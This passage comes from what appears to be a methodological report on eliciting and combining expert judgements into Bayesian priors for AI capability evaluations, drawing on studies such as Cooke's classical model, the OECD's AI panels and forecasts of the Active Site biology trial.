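The two humps are harder to justify. They make sense if the experts hold rival theories, for instance about whether the model can use a certain tool at all. If they don't, there is little reason to think a success rate of 0.38 is much less plausible than both 0.20 and 0.60, and an analyst can replace the pool with a single normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. That curve has a 90% interval of 0.11 to 0.75 and gives a posterior mean of 0.56 after 12 successes.

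With only two experts, the median method is the same as quantile averaging. With the three SHELF experts from the previous section, whose medians were 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, it returns Expert B's distribution. Expert C could raise every answer by 0.20 without changing the result. This helps when an expert is careless or dishonest, but it also discards an honest warning that the model may be far more capable than the other experts think.

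### Which formula suits a cautious prior?

In theory, averaging experts' probabilities (the linear pool) gives too wide a distribution when the experts are well calibrated, while averaging their quantiles can give too narrow a distribution when they are overconfident (*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, 2023). The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how overconfident experts usually are.

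Experts are usually very overconfident. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-analysed 45 published expert panels and found that 75% of the 453 experts failed a standard calibration test at the 5% level. Even if the test questions were so closely related that they carried only half the information they seemed to, 53% would still fail. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report the same test for combined distributions in 33 later studies. Quantile averaging failed in 18 of them and the equal-weight linear pool in one.

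The linear pool did better even for a single best estimate. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the linear pool's median was close to 200. Cooke and colleagues found that across 570 such questions, the typical error of the averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the pool's median. A few extreme answers would distort the average less for success rates, which can't exceed 1.

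Quantile averaging has supporters, and *Forecast combinations* cites research in which it beat both pools when individual forecasts had large biases. But it has another drawback near zero, where its result depends on the scale. If one expert's median is 0.001 and another's is 0.10, the average is about 0.05 on the ordinary scale and 0.01 on the log-odds scale. The logarithmic pool doesn't have this problem, but it lets any one expert rule out a value. If one expert's distribution stops at 0.40, the combined prior assigns zero probability to anything higher, and no test result can raise it.

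For a prior that must not be overconfident, the equal-weight linear pool is the best starting point of the four.

### Extremising

People who forecast yes-or-no events often do the opposite and make the aggregate more confident than the average forecaster. *Extremising* means pushing an aggregate probability away from 50%. A common way is to multiply the average log-odds by a number α greater than 1:

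ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = α × average of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

An α of 2 raises 70% to about 84%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives a similar example, in which 70% becomes 85%.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a coin example in which extremising is correct. The coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Two experts each see a separate flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert now gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads, so the average is also 2/3. But together they have seen two heads, so the correct probability is 3/4, which corresponds to an α of about 1.6. If both experts had watched the same flip, 2/3 would have been correct and extremising would have been a mistake.

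The push should be away from the base rate, the probability everyone would have given without any special evidence, rather than 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing away from 50% would lower the forecast, but the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so pooling their evidence should raise it.

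How far to extremise an average forecast depends on how much evidence the experts share. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive the best aggregate from a model of what each expert has seen. Private evidence justifies extremising because each forecast contains the base rate, and averaging gives it too much weight. Shared evidence weakens this justification, and with enough of it the best aggregate can be less extreme than the average. However, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its assumptions, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm.

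The equivalent of extremising for a distribution is narrowing it. Suppose two experts start from the flat prior, each studies 18 tasks of which earlier models solved 5, and each arrives at Beta(6, 14). If they studied different tasks, the combined prior should be Beta(11, 27), with a weight of 38 tasks. If they studied the same tasks, it should stay at Beta(6, 14), with a weight of 20. Experts on frontier models mostly read the same published scores, and SHELF deliberately sends all of them the same dossier. An analyst should therefore assume that most of the evidence is shared, and should not narrow the pooled prior.

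### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. The *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, uses a test to distinguish them. The experts answer the questions of interest and also *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. The experts work alone and usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each question.

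These percentiles create four bins. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, into each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. If sₖ is the share of N seed answers that fell into bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The *calibration score* C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

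Take three experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| Answers in each bin, from lowest to highest | Truths inside the 90% interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.31 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 of 10 | 0.014 |

The score penalises gross overconfidence severely, but with ten questions it can barely distinguish an expert whose 90% intervals contain 70% of the true values from one whose intervals contain all of them.

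An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the method also has an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the truth and every expert's percentiles, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this range that lies in the expert's bin k, the score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions. The score is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the range and rises as the intervals get narrower.

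Each expert's weight in a linear pool is then proportional to C × information score, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weights much more than the information score does. The third expert in the table would need an information score about 40 times the first expert's to get the same weight, and information scores within a panel seldom differ by nearly that much.

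### Seed questions for AI

Hicks and colleagues say that seed questions should resemble the questions of interest, and that it can be hard to find ones whose answers the experts don't already know. Meeting both conditions is difficult for frontier AI. Questions about public benchmark scores closely resemble the questions of interest, but experts may remember the scores or look them up.

An evaluator's own unpublished results on earlier models are a better source of questions. The evaluator could ask, for example, what share of 40 private hacking tasks a named model solved, with a command line and one attempt per task. It could also run a public model under conditions nobody has reported, such as without tools. The model developer's staff may know some of the answers, so the organisers would have to exclude those questions from the staff's scores.

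The seeds would also need to cover many different models. If one model turns out much stronger than everyone expected, its scores on ten tests will all land in the experts' upper bins, and a sensible expert will look badly calibrated because of a single surprise. Calleo studies this problem in three panels whose seeds measured similar quantities in several regions and periods. The panels' 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more can never raise the equivalent number of independent questions above about 15.

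Such a set of questions would probably need replacing within months, because the answers stop being secret once the evaluator publishes them or gives the experts feedback, and because a new generation of models changes what the experts need to know. An expert who has had a year to learn what last year's models can do could give excellent intervals for them and still misjudge the next one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites advice to prefer questions about future results to questions about past ones. An evaluator could follow this advice by asking about tests due to finish in the next few weeks, but would have to wait for the results before calculating the weights.

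It is also unclear how many questions the method needs. Williams and colleagues cite one estimate that it probably needs more than ten, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

### Does weighting by performance help?

The classical model scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of the 45 studies in Cooke's first collection. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the classical model's own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

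Cross-validation deals with the second half of that objection. The analyst calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and tests the result on the others. Robert Clemen tried this first, leaving out one question at a time. The classical model did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same method and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40.

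Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. It lowers the weight of whichever expert was right about that question. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and a coin comes up heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the combined probability of tails should be 0.5. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining data favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails for that toss drops to 0.32.

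They instead calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts.

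So some experts are better than others, and the classical model can find them. But performance weights won these comparisons because they were more informative, and they were slightly worse calibrated. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% interval. The loss is more serious for a capability prior. Halving the width of the running example's prior would raise its weight from 20 tasks to about 80, so a 20-task test could hardly correct it. With ten seed questions, each split also leaves only two for testing, which is too few to detect moderate overconfidence.

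Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off is part of the problem. With an optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two of eight experts, and the error on new questions was between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 16% to 19%. The scoring rule was independent of Cooke's, but the experts were simulated. An evaluator who has good seed questions should probably use performance weights without a cut-off.

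### A direct comparison with SHELF

Williams and colleagues compared formulas with discussion on a real panel. Three specialists were helping to design a clinical trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Each answered ten seed questions alone, using an online tool, and the three then answered the same questions together in a SHELF meeting. The researchers compared every distribution with the known answers:

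| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the second and third scores, which assess the whole distribution. The classical model, which gave one expert no weight, had the most accurate medians. Equal weighting was close to the classical model on the whole-distribution scores. For some quantities in the trial itself, equal weighting also produced priors with two humps, such as one that made detection rates near 0.8 and 1 probable but 0.9 improbable.

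A comparison with three experts and ten questions is too small to settle which method works best. Williams and colleagues used the leave-one-out method that Colson and Cooke criticise, which may have put the classical model at a disadvantage. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts had misunderstood some of the trial quantities when working alone, and a facilitator corrected this in the meeting. SHELF's distributions were the narrowest, which helped on these questions but would hurt a panel whose discussion had led it to a wrong answer.

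### Forecasting platforms and yes-or-no questions

Forecasting platforms combine judgements from far more people. Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The site hides this median for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones. In prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast.

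Metaculus also used to publish a second aggregate, which it described as weighting forecasters by past performance and then extremising. On questions that resolved in 2021, this aggregate had an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the simple median. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

Many of these questions ask only for the probability that something will happen. A single probability doesn't determine a prior on a capability level, because very different priors can imply the same probability. In the running example, Beta(6, 14) gives a 3.2% chance that the model's success rate exceeds 0.50. Beta(1, 5) gives 3.1%, but its mean is 0.17 rather than 0.30, and it has the weight of 6 tasks rather than 20. If the model then fails all 20 tasks, the first prior leads to an estimate of 0.15 and the second to 0.04.

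A question about a test score also mixes the model's ability with luck. Under the panel's prior, the chance that the model solves at least 12 of the 20 tasks is about 3.5%, but the chance that its true success rate is at least 0.60 is only 0.3%. An analyst who mistook the first number for the second would put far too much probability on high success rates.

Asking about each task separately doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters who give each of the 20 tasks a 30% chance might be sure that the model will solve about six, or they might think there is a 30% chance that it solves all of them and a 70% chance that it solves none. Metaculus's range questions get closer to what an evaluator needs, because each forecaster enters a whole distribution, built from up to five curves. For a long benchmark, where luck has little effect on the score, an aggregate of those distributions could serve as a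 prior almost directly.

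## What exactly should experts be asked about a model?

Every method of combining judgements assumes that the experts answered the same question. If one expert gives 70% for a model with good tools and another gives 5% for a model with none, no formula can combine the two numbers into a sensible prior. Experts can easily end up answering different questions, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, found when it asked computer scientists what AI could do.

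### The OECD's panels on adult skills

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests how well people aged 16 to 65 read and work with numbers in everyday life. It has 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions. In 2016, the OECD invited 11 computer scientists to a two-day workshop and asked them whether AI could answer each question. The experts could answer Yes, Maybe or No.

In 2021, the OECD repeated the exercise with 11 experts, including six from the first panel. They had two weeks to complete an online survey, in which they rated each question 0% (sure that AI would fail), 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% (sure that it would succeed). They then met online for four hours. They disagreed so much about numeracy that in 2022 the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, bringing the numeracy panel to 15.

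To compare the two studies, the OECD counted answers of 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, left out the Maybes, and took the majority view on each question. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports that the share of literacy questions AI could solve rose from 55% to 80%, which makes sense, since large language models arrived in between. But the share of numeracy questions it could solve fell by 14 percentage points.

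The six experts who sat on both panels gave these average numeracy ratings:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one as flexible as a person. His change of interpretation had a large effect on the six experts' average, which rose from 58% to 67%. Without him, it would have risen from 56% to 80%.

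Other experts had the same disagreement. Of the 15 who rated numeracy in the second study, five gave averages of 20% or less and four gave 80% or more. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes a question that divided them. Test-takers see a salesperson's logbook and use a simple formula to work out how much the company owes her for her last trip. The experts who gave high ratings said that developers could train a system on similar tables. Those who gave low ratings accepted that this might work for one question, but doubted that a single system could answer all the questions.

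At least two-thirds of the experts who answered Yes or No agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions but only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. Averaging the ratings would not have resolved the disagreement. The OECD points out that an average near 50% can look like middling performance when half the experts have said 0% and the other half 100%.

According to *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the OECD told experts to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, which a team would build from current techniques in one year with $1 million. This was meant to stop them from judging each question separately, but some did so anyway.

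For the four specialists, the OECD added a description of the skills, nine example questions and a request to describe the system they had in mind. All four found the exercise clear, yet one gave very low ratings and another mostly high ones. This time the ratings differed because the specialists interpreted the year of preparation differently. Three thought that AI would probably be able to pass the test within that year, because research was moving so fast. The fourth agreed, but rated only the techniques that already existed.

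The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities with education tests* reports that the standard deviation of the experts' average numeracy ratings fell from 35 percentage points in the 2021 round to 24 in the 2022 round. The clearer instructions in 2022 may have reduced the disagreement, but comparing 11 people with four others can't show that.

After the 2021 discussion, the OECD invited the experts to revise their ratings, and none did. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the project's methods, report that experts often said during meetings how they would change their answers but never went back to the survey to change them. An evaluator who wants revised answers should collect them before the meeting ends.

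The fall in numeracy may have other explanations. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls the fall implausible and suggests that the 2016 panel may have been too optimistic because there was little research on such problems at the time. The choice of experts also mattered, since the majority view among the six who took part twice showed a rise. But the experts' own explanations show that they were answering different questions.

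### The forecasts for 2026

Both panels also forecast what AI would be able to do in 2026, though only three experts did so in 2016. Their majority view was that AI would solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. In 2021, all 11 experts gave forecasts, and the majority expected AI to solve every question in both tests. The four specialists also expected it to solve the whole numeracy test.

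Nobody seems to have published a test of models on the adult skills questions, so there is no direct score to compare with these forecasts. Even the chapter *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* in the OECD's report on the 2023 survey relies on the experts' judgement that AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions.

The nearest evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. When the OECD gave PISA tasks to two versions of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, both did better than the average student in reading and science. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a PISA-based benchmark for models that process images as well as text. These results suggest the optimists were closer to the truth, but they come from a different test.

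### Five things to specify

A question about a capability level should specify the tasks, the model, its tools, the number of attempts it gets, the work done to elicit the capability, and the scoring rule.

Experts need to see real tasks, because a short description can hide what makes a task hard. One numeracy question in the OECD study asked people to count the bottles in a picture. Most adults would find it easy, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hid many of the bottles from image-recognition systems. An expert who had read only "simple counting" would probably have given a high rating. The evaluator should choose the examples at random from the task pool, since showing only the most impressive tasks would make the test look harder than it is.

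Even if the model is unreleased and the evaluator knows little about it, the question can include its known features, such as the developer, the previous model's score on the same tasks and whether the new model can process images. If the evaluator asks only about "a frontier model", each expert will imagine a different one. Experts should widen their intervals to account for anything the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator should specify anything they control, such as the time limit, so that experts don't have to guess it.

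The number of attempts can change the answer a lot. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If it gets five independent attempts and only one has to succeed, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if the model always solves 30% of the tasks and always fails the rest, its success rate after five attempts is still 30%. An expert who doesn't know how many attempts the model gets could reasonably give either number. The answer can also depend on the model's tools. The OECD's experts warned that computers might struggle with questions that required clicking on an answer, and later versions of the instructions let the experts assume a more convenient format.

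Experts in the OECD discussions disagreed about the amount of work on capability elicitation. The more optimistic experts thought a budget above $10 million would be enough to build a system that mastered the literacy test, while the pessimists thought money wasn't the obstacle. An evaluator can avoid much of this disagreement because the work will actually happen, and can specify in the question who will do it, for how long, and on what date they will stop.

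The question should include the scoring rule, which is easy to forget. If every task has five steps and the model completes the first three each time, it scores 60% with partial credit and 0% without. Experts also need to know whether an answer counts if the model finds it online.

For the running example, the full question might be:

> The evaluators will draw 20 tasks from a large pool of hacking tasks. Ten other tasks, chosen at random from the pool, are attached. The model is the developer's next release. The previous release solved 10% of such tasks under the same conditions. The new model will have a command line, no internet access and one attempt of up to four hours at each task. Before the test, two engineers will spend three weeks improving its prompts and tools on separate practice tasks. A task counts as solved only if the model submits the correct password. If the evaluators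 ran the model on 1,000 tasks like these, how many would it solve?

The experts would then give their limits, median and quartiles as in SHELF. They should also write down what they assumed about anything the question left out, so the facilitator can spot differences before the discussion.

### A wording error in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Respondents can lose track of what they are being asked, even when the question is detailed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects experts' forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In its report, the institute originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

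But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake and explained it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. The answer is a forecast of a vote share, so it doesn't reveal how probable the forecaster thinks slow progress is.

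The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions:

1. How probable is rapid progress?
2. How probable is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They also think that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Their answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

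The best answer to the third question depends on how the organisers score it. If the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, they should answer 36% to minimise the squared error but 20% to minimise the absolute error. Probably few respondents worked this out during a long survey.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That describes the question accurately, but we still don't know which question people had in mind when they answered. The survey item was three and a half pages long and didn't repeat the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal accepts that this was one question out of 18 and doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

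The institute had a good reason to word the question indirectly. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal suggests first asking for each expert's own probability, then asking a separate question that can be scored. An evaluator doesn't need to ask what other experts will think, because the test will produce a result that can be compared with the experts' forecasts.

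Bouchard also criticised the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which could make faster progress seem more normal. Similarly, a capability question with ranges of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on may lead experts to think that a success rate of 1% isn't worth distinguishing from 15%.

### Asking about results instead of parameters

A hierarchical model needs priors for the overall level and for the spread between task families, both on the log-odds scale. Few AI experts could say what standard deviation they expect in log-odds, but most could say how many tasks they expect an AI model to solve.

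Bockting and Bürkner (2025), who describe *elicito*, a software package for building priors from experts' answers, call the first approach structural and the second predictive. In *predictive elicitation*, experts describe observable results, and the analyst works out which priors would produce them. Experts find questions about results easier to answer, but their answers often leave the parameters only loosely determined.

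The test has only 20 tasks, but the sample question above asks about 1,000 so that luck adds almost nothing to the width of the interval. Under the panel's Beta(6, 14) prior, a 90% interval for the score on 20 tasks is 2 to 11 successes, or a proportion of 0.10 to 0.55. If the analyst treated that as an interval for the success rate, the prior would count for as much as about 9 tasks instead of 20.

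### Converting the panel's answer to log-odds

Converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the median and 90% interval from the running example become:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | −1.73 | −0.85 | 0 |

On the log-odds scale, the lower limit is 0.89 below the median and the upper limit is 0.85 above it. That is close enough to symmetrical for a normal distribution, whose mean is the same as its median. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the standard deviation is

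(0 − (−1.73)) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.53

The prior is therefore roughly Normal(−0.85, 0.53). Converting its percentiles back to success rates gives 0.15, 0.30 and 0.51. The prior carries the weight of about 17 tasks, slightly fewer than the 20 for Beta(6, 14), whose interval ended at 0.48.

If the panel's answers had been far from symmetrical on this scale, the analyst could have used a skewed distribution or asked the experts whether they intended the asymmetry. For example, a median of 0.30 with limits of 0.02 and 0.50 would suggest that the experts see some chance that the model lacks an essential skill.

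An analyst can also go wrong by using this distribution directly for the overall level in a hierarchical model. The experts estimated the average success rate across all tasks, but that parameter describes a typical task. The two differ when tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose the tasks' log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, as they might if the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A typical task with log-odds of −0.85 has a success rate of 0.30, but the average across tasks is about 0.40, because the easy tasks raise the average more than the hard ones lower it. To get an average of 0.30, the analyst would have to lower the overall level to about −1.8.

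### Asking about the spread between families

The HiBayES example in the first section gave the spread between domains a HalfNormal(0.1) prior. It is hard to judge that number directly, but an evaluator can ask about the same thing in ordinary terms:

> Suppose the model solves 30% of the tasks in a typical family. Now think of a family where it does unusually well, so that only one family in ten has a higher success rate. What share of that family's tasks does it solve?

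Fixing the typical family at 30% keeps the experts' uncertainty about the model's overall ability out of their answers about how much families differ.

Suppose the experts answer 55%. The log-odds of 0.55 are 0.20, which is 1.05 above the typical family's −0.85. In a normal distribution, one value in ten is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the spread is 1.05 / 1.28, or about 0.82.

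The experts will also be unsure about this answer. If their 90% interval for the unusually good family is 42% to 80%, the same calculation gives a spread between 0.41 and 1.74. A lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the spread is normal) with a median of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.44 on the log scale fits all three values well, so the analyst can use it as the prior for the spread.

The evaluator can check the answer by also asking about an unusually bad family. With a spread of 0.82, the model should solve about 13% of that family's tasks. If the experts say 2%, the families probably don't follow a normal distribution, and a single number for the spread will understate how badly the model could do on its weakest family.

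### Letting experts correct the simulated results

Each step from the experts' answers to a finished prior can introduce a mistake. The prior predictive check, which the first section introduced, lets the experts catch it. The analyst draws a success rate θ from the prior, simulates a test with that success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated scores follow the *prior predictive distribution*:

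p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here y is the test score, p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the probability of that score if the success rate is θ. For a hierarchical model, the analyst also draws a spread, a success rate for each family and one for each task.

Simulated results would quickly expose an unsuitable prior for the spread. If a typical family has a success rate of 30% and the spread is 0.82, the weakest of four families would succeed about 16% of the time and the strongest about 50%. With a spread of 0.1, those rates would be about 28% and 32%. An expert who knows nothing about log-odds could still say that the second pair is too close together.

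In the running example, the Beta(6, 14) prior gives a 0.8% chance that the model solves none of the 20 tasks and a 3.5% chance that it solves at least 12. Suppose the experts accept the second number but think the first should be about 5%, because some earlier models failed every task of this kind. The analyst has at least two ways to make the change:

| Prior | Chance of 0 solved | Chance of 12 or more solved |
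|---|---|---|
| Beta(6, 14) | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Wider prior, Beta(1.8, 4.2) | 5% | 10% |
| 96% Beta(6, 14), 4% a success rate of practically zero | 5% | 3.4% |

The wider prior corrects the first number but triples the second, and its weight falls from 20 tasks to 6. The mixture in the last row matches both judgements the experts gave. It also describes their reasoning better, since they think the model will either have the necessary skills or fail completely.

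With more complicated models, the analyst can let a computer search for a suitable prior. Bockting and Bürkner's software simulates results from a candidate prior, measures how far they are from the experts' answers, and adjusts the prior to reduce the total mismatch:

L(λ) = Σ wₘ Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

In this formula, λ stands for the numbers that define the prior, such as its mean and standard deviation. For each question m, t̂ₘ is the experts' answer, tₘ(λ) is the answer the prior implies, Dₘ measures the difference between them, and wₘ is the weight the analyst gives that question.

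More than one prior can produce a small mismatch. If experts say only that they expect the model to solve six tasks on average, Beta(6, 14) and Beta(1.8, 4.2) both fit perfectly. Bockting and Bürkner therefore recommend running the software's search several times from different starting points and showing the resulting priors to the experts. If some look implausible, the analyst needs to ask another question.

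The experts should do all this before they see any real results, and the analyst should keep their original answers alongside the corrected ones. The check can show that the prior doesn't express what the experts believe, but it can't show that their beliefs are wrong. For example, if the whole panel is sure that a model will fail, they will approve simulations in which it does.

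## What happened when experts predicted the result of a particular AI study?

Testing whether experts were right requires real results, because simulated results can show only whether a prior matches what the experts believe. Researchers have rarely published forecasts of a particular AI study alongside its result. In one case, experts underestimated how well an AI model would answer questions on its own. In two others, both randomised trials, experts overestimated how much AI would help people with their work.

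### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about solving problems that come up in experiments with viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. According to the study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030.

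The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already caught up with the top team by April 2025.

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. Anyone who relied on the experts' forecast of AI progress would have planned for a 0.3% risk when, by the experts' own estimates, it was already 1.5%.

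The experts' calibration is harder to judge. An expert who saw a 45% chance that AI would reach the threshold by 2030 and one who saw a 1% chance could both give a median date after 2030, but the result should have surprised the second far more. The researchers also measured the virologists' performance only after the survey, so respondents presumably had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well the top team would do. Some may have been roughly right about AI but overrated the virologists. An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking for a model's success rate, because experts can give a whole distribution and don't need to know how well people perform.

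### The Active Site trial

In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial writes that it was unclear in early 2025 whether AI models would be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but a model that answers such questions well might still be little help with laboratory work.

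Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on biology, ran the trial that summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe randomly dividing 153 novices into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models. They had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models finished all three, as did five of the 76 without them.

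Active Site had asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit:

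| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Bad luck can't explain the forecasting error for the group with language models. If each participant had had a 27% chance of finishing, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still have been only 0.4%. The forecasts for the other group fit the results better. A true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, and the superforecasters' 8% was very close to the observed rate.

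The trial is weaker evidence on whether respondents were wrong about the benefit of AI. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Language models may have doubled a novice's chance of finishing, with the trial too small to show it. The increase of 15 percentage points implied by the overall medians is much less plausible, since the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points.

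The virologists' forecasts show why the choice of quantity matters. They were furthest from both success rates, but their medians imply the smallest ratio, 1.3, which was the closest to the observed 0.8. The ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the ratio that the median virologist had in mind. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the trial's tasks in a hierarchical model and also estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may have judged reasonably well how much AI helps but misjudged how much a beginner can do alone.

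The ranking of the groups is uncertain too. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups stayed in the same order in just over 75% of the samples. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. The smallest p-value was 0.065, for the difference between the virologists and everyone else in their predictions for the study group with language models. For the difference between the superforecasters and all the experts, the p-values were 0.24 for that study group and 0.73 for the one without language models.

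Both success rates also turned out to be low, so any group that tended to give low numbers would have looked accurate. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the same tendency would have made forecasts less accurate. One trial therefore can't show that superforecasters are better at predicting AI results in general, which matters when choosing a panel.

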